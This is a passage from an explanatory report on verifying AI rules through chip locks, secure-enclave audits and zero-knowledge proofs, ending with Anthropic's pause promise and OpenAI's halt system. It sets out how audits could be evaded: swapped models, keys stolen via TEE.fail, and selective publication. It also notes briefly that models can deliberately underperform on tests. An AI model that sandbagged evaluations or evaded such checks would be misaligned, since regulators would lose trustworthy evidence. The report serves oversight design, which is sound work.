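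A state might also find a flaw that let it disable the lock on its own chips, and then refuse to sign the repair. It would then be free of rules that still bound everyone else. Partly for this reason, an agreement that used the chips only to produce evidence would probably be more stable, according to the paper. If one side broke the agreement, the other could respond immediately because it wouldn't have to unlock its own chips first.

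A developer could also bind itself. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which a chip's owner accepts a ruleset that it cannot cancel for a fixed period. Others can verify that the ruleset is in force. This is stronger than a published promise and needs no outside body to write the rules. But the developer chooses the rules and can decline to renew them when the period ends.

NVIDIA objects that built-in kill switches "create single points of failure". It cites the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still allowing officials to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to oppose controls on its products, but the comparison is a reasonable warning. Splitting the key among several holders would make it harder to steal but would not protect against a bug in firmware that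 every chip runs.

American law does not yet require anything like this. The Chip Security Act would neither require nor prohibit kill switches, although *The Chip Security Act*, a supportive page from the Center for AI Safety, says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that the version it analysed would have the Commerce Department study whether further mechanisms are needed, including ones that slow a chip down or switch it off.

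### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers from using a chip for one particular purpose. When it launched the RTX 3060 graphics card in early 2021, miners were buying graphics cards in large numbers to mine Ether. Nvidia wanted the new card to reach gamers, according to Windows Central's *Did NVIDIA just give up on slowing the RTX 3060 down*, so it added a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining Ether. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a forum post inviting research proposals, cites Nvidia's mining limits as evidence that similar systems could verify how people use AI hardware.

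Nvidia told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing" (Legit Reviews, *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*). The driver, which is the software that lets a computer use the card, had to complete a secure handshake with the chip and the card's built-in firmware. Early reports that miners had beaten the limiter actually involved a different currency, Ravencoin (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*).

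Then, in March 2021, Nvidia itself disabled the limiter by releasing a test driver that restored full mining speed in some configurations. Owners only had to install it. Nvidia's spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already available elsewhere, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

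Nvidia put limiters on later cards too. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using miners that September, which left little mining for the limiters to prevent.

A flexHEG should be much harder to defeat than a cheap consumer card with no sealed enclosure. Its update system would also address mistakes like the one with Nvidia's driver. Several parties would have to sign each release, so more people would have a chance to notice an error. If they all missed it, the faulty version would expire after a few months, and chips that had installed a newer version could not go back to it. Copies of Nvidia's driver remained useful because it had no expiry date.

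Other parts of the episode apply better to limits on AI training. Engineers need ways to turn off a lock while they test a product, and any of these could leak. Nvidia alone held the keys, and it sold the card whether or not the limiter worked. A manufacturer enforcing a compute cap might likewise have little to lose from a weak lock unless a government penalised it. The attackers in 2021 and 2022 wanted to mine cryptocurrency more profitably, whereas a frontier AI developer or a government could spend billions on breaking a lock.

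### Whether it is enough to detect tampering

Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, has argued for governing AI by controlling computing power, but has tried to temper enthusiasm for building enforcement into chips. In one of several papers of his that Ansari reviews, Heim, Girish Sastry and others call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". In another, Heim and his colleagues judge that cloud companies cannot yet verify the details of a customer's work without seeing the customer's code or data, but note that these companies can already suspend customers who break the rules, and often do. Heim also warns that intrusive controls could threaten civil liberties and entrench the power of those who already control computing.

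The case for relying on cloud companies is strong when a developer rents its chips, but weaker when it owns its data centres, because then no outside company can cut off its access.

Proponents reply that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that it should make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminal groups. A government's laboratory could probably defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect cheating with nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it. Ansari is more worried that a government might tamper with the design or manufacture of the chips, which could compromise an entire production run.

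This reply works for evidence controls, but Petrie and Aarne show why it is not enough for blocking controls. For reports about past use, they think it is enough that nobody can tamper with many chips unnoticed. A guarantee about future use also requires the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker gets past the lock. Suppose the developer in the earlier example breaks open its enclosures just after a quarterly inspection. It could continue past 10²⁶ operations on day 29 and train without authorisation for about two months before the inspectors returned.

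A national regulator could still deter this if the penalty were large enough, because the developer has assets to seize and executives to prosecute. Ansari's standard may therefore be good enough for domestic law, even with early flexHEGs whose physical security is imperfect. A treaty partner would have no court to turn to. It could threaten to resume its own training, but by then the other side would already have the model.

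## Safety audits run inside secure hardware

The example rule requires an outside evaluator to test a model before the developer trains it further. Chips that could enforce this pause in training do not exist yet. The evaluator also needs to know that the model it tested is the one the developer goes on to train or sell, and processors with secure enclaves, which can already be bought, can help with this.

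### What an audit contract can assure

An auditor could be sure which model it was testing if it ran a copy of the weights on its own computers. Developers usually won't allow that, because anyone who has the weights can run the model or pass it on. Instead, the auditor sends its questions to a model on the developer's computers and takes the developer's word for which model answered. The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train the model on them, which would make the score meaningless.

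Audits currently rely on contracts or manual processes, as Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues note in *Attestable Audits* (2025). A contract might require the developer to submit the version of the model it plans to release and to keep no record of the test questions, and require the auditor to keep what it learns about the model secret. Either party can then be held liable for a breach. The contract can also cover things no machine can check, such as whether the developer's staff answer the auditor's questions honestly.

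But the contract gives neither side a way to detect the other's breach. If the developer swaps in a more cautious model for the test, the auditor sees a good score and no sign that anything is wrong. Even an auditor that finds out may do nothing in order to keep its customer, like the cloud company in the earlier example.

The two sides could also agree to supervised access. Harack and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine source code under tight physical controls. Inspectors can wipe a computer's memory afterwards, but they will still remember what they saw, so for sensitive cases Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years. An audit inside an enclave doesn't require anyone to see the other side's secrets.

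### How an enclave proves what it is running

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never receives, but the machine's owner can still switch the enclave off. Early enclaves had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so they have room for AI software.

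Outsiders also need to know which program is in the enclave before they trust it with a secret. Remote attestation tells them. It builds on the signed exchange described earlier and adds a safe way to send the secret:

1. As the enclave starts, the processor computes a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The software generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the enclave.
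3. The machine signs a report containing the measurement and the new public key. The signing key traces back to a secret built into the chip, and the manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the chip is genuine.
4. A verifier checks the signature and the certificate, confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked them, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. Anyone satisfied with the result uses the public key to send encrypted data, which only the software in that enclave can decrypt.

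Step 4 works well when the software is public, because the verifier can compute the expected measurement itself. If the software is secret, its maker has to supply that measurement, and the verifier learns only that the running software matches it, as Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit*. Imamura proposes publishing the audit program so that anyone can inspect it, while keeping what it audits secret.

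This arrangement relies on the chip manufacturer, which certifies chips and can revoke them. A dishonest manufacturer could certify a fake chip, and outsiders cannot easily check its work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the version on Nvidia's GPUs, describes a proprietary and highly complex system that is difficult to inspect. A regulator that accepts attested audits therefore still has to trust the manufacturer, although not the company under audit.

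### One audit, from loading to use

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed a procedure for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, and the results go into a public log.

The first stage is optional and is used when the model is too large for the audit enclave. The developer sends an encrypted copy to a separate enclave, where a program compresses it by storing each weight less precisely. That enclave signs the fingerprints of the full and compressed models together and publishes them, so the developer cannot pass off another model as the compressed version.

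The audit begins when a fresh enclave starts and publishes its attestation report. After both parties check the report, the developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test program and questions. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that keeps the test program and the model from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The enclave then signs a statement linking the model's fingerprint, the test's fingerprint and the score, publishes it in the log, and shuts down.

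Later, the developer serves the model to customers from another enclave. This enclave downloads the signed statement, compares the fingerprint in it with that of the loaded model, and shuts down if they differ. If they match, a customer checks the enclave's attestation report and sends an encrypted question. The enclave returns the answer with a signature that covers the model's fingerprint, the question, the answer and the audit score. A customer who receives a dangerous answer can therefore show a regulator which model gave it and how that model had scored. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident.

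The test program produces only one overall score, which limits what a dishonest auditor could steal. A score from 0 to 99.9 has 1,000 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits, whereas even the small compressed model in the prototype has more than 30 billion bits of weights.

A bug could easily get into the audit's code. The paper's text says that the enclave signs the two fingerprints and the score, but in the pseudocode it signs only the fingerprints. If a programmer followed the pseudocode exactly, a developer could publish any score beside a genuine signature.

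### What it costs to run

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPUs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarization), and ToxicChat (user messages that may draw out toxic replies). They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor that had the same number of cores, and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits.

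| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only 10 per cent slower than the ordinary processor, but it needed a larger rented machine, which roughly doubled the cost. The lack of a GPU had a far larger effect on both speed and cost. At these rates, an audit that used 10 million tokens would take one enclave 63 days and cost $580, while the GPU would finish in 14 hours for $12.

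Compression may be a greater problem for an auditor than cost. The compressed model gave about as many toxic replies as the full one (12 in 500, compared with 13) but did worse on knowledge questions, partly because it had lost precision. An auditor testing for dangerous knowledge might therefore pass a compressed copy of a model that would fail at full precision.

Newer chips remove much of the need for compression. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protected area from the processor to the GPUs and encrypts the links between them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation. Two months later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported tests that ran the same work with the protection on and off, on a machine with eight of Nvidia's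 B200 chips. For a model with 229 billion parameters, protection reduced output by about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight. Training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent.

Standard software, however, could lose 30 to 40 per cent of its performance because it was not suited to the hardware. Each instruction the processor sends to a GPU takes longer through an encrypted channel, and generating a single token can require hundreds of instructions. In one artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Sending the instructions as one bundle reduced this to 1.04 times.

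Slower processing is therefore no longer a good reason to reject attested audits of models that fit on one such machine. Asad and Grunseid measured speed but not security, and they did not test models spread across several machines.

### What a signed score leaves open

An attested audit proves that a particular test program ran on a particular model and gave a particular score. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call this computational integrity and distinguish it from whether the program does what people wanted. For example, a verified score on a multiple-choice exam reveals little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that even a verified score needs a separate analysis of whether the rule behind it addresses the danger. Some models can also deliberately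 do badly on tests, and the enclave would still sign the result. A statute can decide who chooses the tests and how often they must revise them, but it cannot guarantee that the tests are informative.

The fingerprint identifies the model's weights, but the same weights can behave differently with other instructions, more time to reason, or tools such as a web browser. A contract could require the developer to submit the model with the tools and instructions it will be deployed with, and to request a new audit when these change. The audits also rely on customers to check the signatures, and outsiders don't see how the company's own staff use a model. A statute could forbid public and internal use of unaudited models and let a regulator check without notice.

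Imamura warns that a developer might run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Models' outputs are partly random, so a model with a 30 per cent chance of passing a test has an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. In the Cambridge design, the auditor must load its test each time, so it knows about every attempt, but the developer could try several auditors. Imamura advises whoever relies on the results to specify in advance which audits they require. A legal duty to report every attempt would also help.

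Finally, the developer could hide another model from auditors. Baker and colleagues treat checking declared models and searching for undeclared ones as separate tasks, and an audit enclave helps only with the first. The law can require a developer to declare its models, protect employees who report a hidden one, and let investigators interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider such measures relatively simple because they need no new technology. How well the measures work depends on how many employees know about the violation, how loyal those employees are, and how well they lie.

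### When the audited company owns the machine

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published an attack called TEE.fail. It lets someone with physical access to a server extract the keys that sign attestation reports, and it works on current Intel and AMD server processors. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. The stolen keys also undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the processor beside them. TEE.fail extends an attack on older machines that researchers at the same two universities had recently published. A separate team had also published an attack on older machines.

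The manufacturers regard this kind of access as outside what their products protect against. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to provide mitigations. Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research had not changed its earlier position on physical attacks. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks either. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees with this exclusion, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

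The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank mostly fears hackers and other customers, and the cloud company has guards and no interest in stealing from it. But in a safety audit, the company with the strongest reason to cheat may own the building, employ the engineers and have months to work on the hardware. With a stolen key, it could sign a report falsely stating that the approved test had run and produced a good score. If it defeated the enclave's encryption, it could also read the auditor's secret questions.

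Schnabl and colleagues wrote before TEE.fail and relied on encrypted memory to stop physical attackers. Their prototype was less exposed than a developer's data centre would be, because it ran on machines owned by Amazon, and a developer renting them could not easily have reached the hardware.

The cost of a $1,000 attack would not deter a developer that stands to gain $2 billion from skipping an evaluation, as in the earlier example. The only deterrent would be the risk of detection, and a forged report passes the verifier's checks because it is signed with a genuine key. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft. Imamura points out that audits signed under a revoked version then fail verification, so the auditor has to run them again.

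Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A developer would then have to forge a report from each enclave to fool someone who required all the results to agree. But every additional enclave would also hold the model and the audit questions, so breaking into any one of them could expose both.

### Neutral premises, inspections and seals

Imamura recommends putting the audit machine with a third party that has no reason to attack either side, such as a cloud company. The auditor then has to confirm that the audit happened there, because an ordinary attestation report shows what software is running but not where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signature from a security chip that the cloud company has certified. This ties the report to a machine in the company's data centre, and the paper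 demonstrates it on Google's cloud.

The method assumes that a cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That is plausible for most customers but less reassuring for frontier AI, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in AI developers and build their own models. An auditor would need to choose a host with no stake in the company under audit.

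The developer also takes a risk, since its weights would be in a building it does not control. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for inspections between rival states, where both sides check the equipment and nothing enters or leaves unless both consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the machines if it feared an attack. They concede that such a building faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. The politics would be easier for a national regulator, but a frontier model would be just as attractive to thieves.

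If the developer insists on using its own data centre, inspectors can examine the audit machine before it starts work and put seals on it that show whether anyone has opened it. Cameras and other sensors can monitor it between visits. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to visit often at first, and later only for equipment changes, random checks and challenges. Most of these measures should not endanger the developer's secrets, because they detect when someone opens a server but don't record what it computes.

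Technicians may have to break a seal to repair a failed server, so the audit contract or a statute has to specify what happens when a seal is broken, even if there is no proof of cheating. Either could give inspectors the right to enter at short notice, suspend every score from that machine until the auditor has repeated the tests elsewhere, and make the developer pay for the repeats. Without such terms, the developer could blame the broken seal on a routine repair and keep using the old score to sell the model.

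## Zero-knowledge proofs about a model's training and behaviour

An attested audit is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, and a developer that owns the chip may be able to extract its signing key. Cryptography offers another way to check a computation, even if the developer owns all the hardware. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights and later proves mathematically that the model with that fingerprint gives a particular answer to a particular question. The proof is called zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

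### Committing to a model

The published fingerprint is a cryptographic commitment. The developer computes it with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights that produces the same string. The developer therefore cannot swap the model undetected after publishing the fingerprint. If outsiders might guess the data, the developer hashes it together with a secret random number so that they cannot confirm a guess by hashing it.

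A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one weight without revealing the rest. Software computes a fingerprint of each weight, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one remains, which the developer publishes. To reveal a weight, the developer sends it with one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree, and the checker uses these to recompute the final fingerprint and compare it with the published one. A tree over 7 billion weights has 33 levels, so the extra data is about a kilobyte.

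### From an answer to a proof

Take a toy model with two secret weights, 4 and −3. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. A regulator who has the commitment sends the inputs 5 and 2, and the developer replies 14. The claim that the committed model gave this answer becomes five conditions:

1. a = w₁ × 5
2. b = w₂ × 2
3. s = a + b
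4. The pair (s, 14) appears in a public table that pairs each total with the correct output.
5. w₁ and w₂ are the weights behind the published commitment.

The true weights give a = 20, b = −6 and s = 14, so all five conditions hold. The table covers the one step that is neither addition nor multiplication. Without the fifth condition, the claim would be nearly worthless, because many other weights, such as 2 and 2, also produce 14.

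The developer could show the regulator every value, but that would disclose the weights, and for a real model the check would take as long as running the model. Checking a few conditions at random would probably miss a single false one among billions. Proof systems avoid this by encoding the values as a curve. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at a point picked at random from a million gives at most a one-in-a-million chance of mistaking one for the other. More complicated curves can meet more often, but still at a tiny share of the available points. One false value changes the curve almost everywhere, so a few random checks will expose it.

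The developer commits to the curve before it learns which points the regulator will check. It then reveals the curve's values at those points, with evidence that they match the commitment, and the regulator tests whether the conditions hold there. A zero-knowledge system also masks the values with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

In most systems, software computes the check points from a fingerprint of everything the developer has committed to, so the regulator doesn't need to take part. This method is called Fiat–Shamir. If the developer altered a value to suit the points, the points would change. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later.

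Some zero-knowledge proof systems depend on public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The organisers therefore generate the parameters in a public ceremony, with many participants who are supposed to destroy their shares of the secret. Systems built only on hash functions avoid this problem, but their proofs are larger.

### What proofs cost

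Proving takes much longer than running the model, because the software has to account for every intermediate value. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) timed zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters and found that proving one query took 388 seconds on a consumer GPU. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, with only 16 tokens of text and no GPU.

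Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them takes. FlashProve, introduced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), handles a model with about 400 billion parameters and keeps the weights hidden. Its overhead is 70 to 95 times (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Both require the developer to run a specially adapted version of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove answers from ordinary serving software instead, and needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

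| System | Parameters | What it proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, timed by Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion | One query | 388 s |
| Sable (Solberg) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | About 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | The last token after a 1,024-token text | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | 0.6 billion | One response from unmodified software | 450 s |

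Models are adapted because proof systems work with whole numbers, while models normally use rounded decimals whose last digits can vary with the hardware. On a standard text, the most likely next token in Solberg's whole-number version matched the original model's at 86.3 per cent of positions. Its scores on two common benchmarks stayed within two points of the original's for the two models tested. An evaluator should therefore test the whole-number version, and the developer has to serve that version for the proofs to apply to what customers receive.

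The enclave audit in the previous section used 10 million tokens. Covering those tokens would take about 2,440 of Solberg's proofs. At his estimate of 6.4 cents each, the proofs would cost about $156 and occupy one GPU for 2.6 days. Cost is therefore no longer a strong objection to proving an audit of a mid-sized model. But proving every answer to customers would still multiply a developer's computing bill by 40 or more.

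Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. About eight audits of roughly 2,500 proofs each would reach that number. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. It can also check a whole stored reply, but against a looser standard.

### Opening a random sample

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the computation by leaving out the curves. For each query, the developer commits to a trace, a record of the output of every neuron in the model. The verifier picks a few entries at random, and the developer opens them along with the relevant weights.

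If a fraction f of the entries is false and the verifier opens k of them, each has a 1 − f chance of being true. The chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the entries in a record are false, opening 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, however long the record is. But if only one entry in 10,000 is false, 300 openings give a 3 per cent chance, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 openings.

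The formula assumes that the verifier can recognise a false entry when opening it. Anchuri and colleagues found that this assumption often fails for neural networks. When a provider runs a different model, the early layers may behave almost identically, and most differences appear in later layers. A randomly chosen entry can therefore pass even though the final answer is wrong.

The solution is to check a whole path. The verifier picks a random output neuron and recomputes its value from the committed weights and the neurons that feed it. It then does the same for one of those neurons, and so on back to the original question, which the provider cannot change. On the 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for the full proof. The verifier receives about 3.4 megabytes of data and checks it in 12 milliseconds.

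The method gains this speed by giving up some secrecy, since each check reveals some weights and internal values. It also provides a narrower assurance, as it is designed to catch a provider that substitutes another model. In tests, it distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version on all 25 texts. The researchers also tried to forge traces for the chat version, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to accepting one. These experiments rule out particular attacks, but security against a provider that can write any trace it likes remains an open problem for language models.

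A provider could falsify one neuron in a layer of 4,096. A random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron, so the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95 per cent chance of detection. At 3.4 megabytes each, the paths would total 42 gigabytes for one answer, unless they share much of their data.

Anchuri and colleagues reply that penalties can make a low chance of detection enough to deter cheating. This works when the gain from cheating is small. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* (2025) that a provider may secretly use a smaller model to save money. If that saves one cent per query and the chance of detection is 1 in 4,096, a fine of $41 per query would deter it. At the same odds, deterring a single breach worth $2 billion would take a fine of more than $8 trillion, which no developer could pay.

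### A framework for auditors

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework for making zero-knowledge proofs part of routine audits. In the paper's example, a bank must show an auditor that an approved model calculated its credit scores, but does not want to disclose the model. The bank's engineers record what the audit is for and which proof system they chose. The software then takes the bank and the auditor through setup, exchange of the verification key, proof generation and verification.

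The tests of ZKMLOps used small models. Two very different proof systems each took roughly half a second to prove a result from a 110-parameter model. Proofs for image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds. These times hardly varied because the software padded every classifier's calculation to the same length, so they are not evidence that proofs for larger models would be as fast. ZKMLOps itself added about half a second, whatever the size of the model.

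The tests showed that a company can change proof systems without rebuilding its audit process. Scaramuzza and colleagues leave it to future work to show that the process works for frontier models or in a real regulatory audit. FlashProve handles a model more than 100,000 times as large as the biggest classifier in these tests. The researchers recommend full proofs for occasional audits of individual decisions, when the auditor may need to recheck the evidence months later. They prefer sampling for a continuous stream of answers.

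### Proofs of training

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because training involves far more computation, depends on random choices, and changes the weights at every step. Allen and colleagues judge that existing methods fall far short of what state-of-the-art models would require. If proving a computation took 41 to 50 times as much computing as running it, as it does for Solberg's answers, proving a 29-day training run on 100,000 chips would take another three to four years on the same chips.

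Researchers have produced zero-knowledge proofs of training for image classifiers and recommendation systems. In ZkAudit, which Allen and colleagues describe, the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data, such as whether it contains certain copyrighted works, and receive a proof with each answer.

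Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the operations it covers takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. A full training run can use trillions of tokens, compared with the 512 in the challenge. Another system, VeriLoRA, covers only a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights.

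*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with enclaves to check fine-tuning done by a cloud company. The company divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and commits to the values at the edges of each block. The customer later chooses blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them. The enclave only has to hold one block at a time, so the method works for models too large to fit inside it. If the company cheated in 1 per cent of the blocks, checking 300 would catch it about 95 per cent of the time, but a single corrupted block among 10,000 would probably go undetected. The customer also has to trust the original model's published fingerprint, because the method does not check how that model was trained.

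### Outside the commitment

A proof, like an enclave audit, covers only models the developer has declared. Even a complete proof of training would show only that a declared run produced a declared model. A regulator enforcing the 10²⁶ limit would still have to look for undeclared runs.

The commitment may also leave out things that affect the answer. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check the random sampling normally used to generate text, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes as a complete, shorter one. Solberg's system covers both, so what a proof guarantees depends heavily on the exact claim its designers chose to prove.

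Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a related problem, the deployment integrity gap, in which a company could keep producing proofs from the approved model while its customers used another. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Attestation from an enclave could show which model the company is running, but would again require trusting the chip.

A regulator could instead demand proofs that the approved model produced answers customers have already received. The developer would have to sign every answer as it was sent, without knowing which ones the regulator would choose. If the developer had used another model for 1 per cent of the answers, a regulator that checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. At Solberg's prices, those 300 proofs would cost about $19. The chance of detection would be lower if the substitute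 model sometimes gave the same answer as the approved one, as it might for short answers especially.

A zero-knowledge proof, like a lock on a chip, cannot apply a standard such as "safe", because nobody knows how to write that standard as equations. Some researchers have proved that training followed a fairness rule, but only after somebody chose a numerical measure of fairness. A regulator or a court still has to decide whether the measure is a good one.

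### Flaws in the proof system

A proof is only as reliable as the conditions its designers wrote and the software that checks them. If the designers leave out a condition, a false claim can pass. Solberg gives the example of his own system, where numbers wrap round at about 2 billion, like the hours on a clock. A total that is wrong by exactly that amount looks correct unless another condition limits its size, so his design limits the size of every quantity.

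The Solana blockchain had a different kind of error in 2025, in a program that checked zero-knowledge proofs for token transfers with hidden amounts. The program was supposed to compute the check points from a fingerprint of everything the prover had committed to, but its developers had left some of the values out of the fingerprint. A dishonest prover could have adjusted those values after seeing the points. According to the Solana Foundation's account in May 2025, an attacker could have used forged proofs to create unlimited numbers of the affected tokens or withdraw other people's. Someone reported the flaw privately in April, most of the network's operators installed a patch within days, and the foundation knew of no theft.

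The method's mathematics was sound, but the developers had introduced a bug when they applied it. A similar bug in an AI audit could be harder to notice, because a forged proof would leave no missing money. Anthropic and its collaborators reduced this risk by writing computer-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound and keeps the weights secret. These proofs cover the design but not the code that runs it, which the researchers only tested. The code is public, so outsiders can look for mistakes. This matters because a regulator might use the system to check the company that wrote it.

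### A proof in a dispute

Suppose a customer receives dangerous instructions and the developer denies that its approved model wrote them. A valid proof could show that the committed model gives those instructions in response to the customer's prompt, without anyone having to trust the developer's engineers. The developer's signature on the instructions would show that the developer sent them. A court would still have to decide whether the developer had tested the model adequately and whether the instructions caused any harm.

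If a second organisation holds a copy of the weights, the court may not need a full proof. Each side runs the model and commits to its state after every step. If their results differ, a referee compares their states at the halfway point. If those match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. Repeating this narrows a trillion steps to one in about 40 rounds, and the referee then recomputes that step. Both sides need software that gives identical results, because differences in rounding could look like cheating.

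Old proofs may also lose their value as evidence. A powerful quantum computer could forge new proofs in the system that Scaramuzza and colleagues use in their bank example. They accept this risk because they expect the evidence to matter for only five to ten years. Developers could reduce the risk by depositing each proof with a regulator when they make it, since a later forgery would lack the earlier date.

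Usually only the developer has the weights, so only the developer can produce the proof. If it expects the result to be damaging, it can refuse or claim to have lost the records, and the proof system cannot prevent this. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development. A statute or contract imposing those requirements would have to specify when the developer must publish its commitments, how long it must keep its records, and how quickly it must produce a proof for an answer the regulator selects. It would also have to treat a missing proof as a breach, because otherwise a developer that had used the wrong model would have a reason to withhold the proof.

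## Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's halt system

In most of the arrangements described so far, someone other than the developer holds a key, certifies a machine or can demand a proof. AI developers have also tried to restrain themselves. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in writing to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company could rewrite this promise, and dropped it in February 2026. Later that year OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a system that can cut off its own research models in under a minute, though OpenAI's management can overrule it.

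### A promise with an update procedure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, was a set of if-then safety commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

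Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build more capable models faster than it could protect them to the required level. The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. No regulator, customer or rival had to agree to a change, and ordinarily none of them could have sued over a breach.

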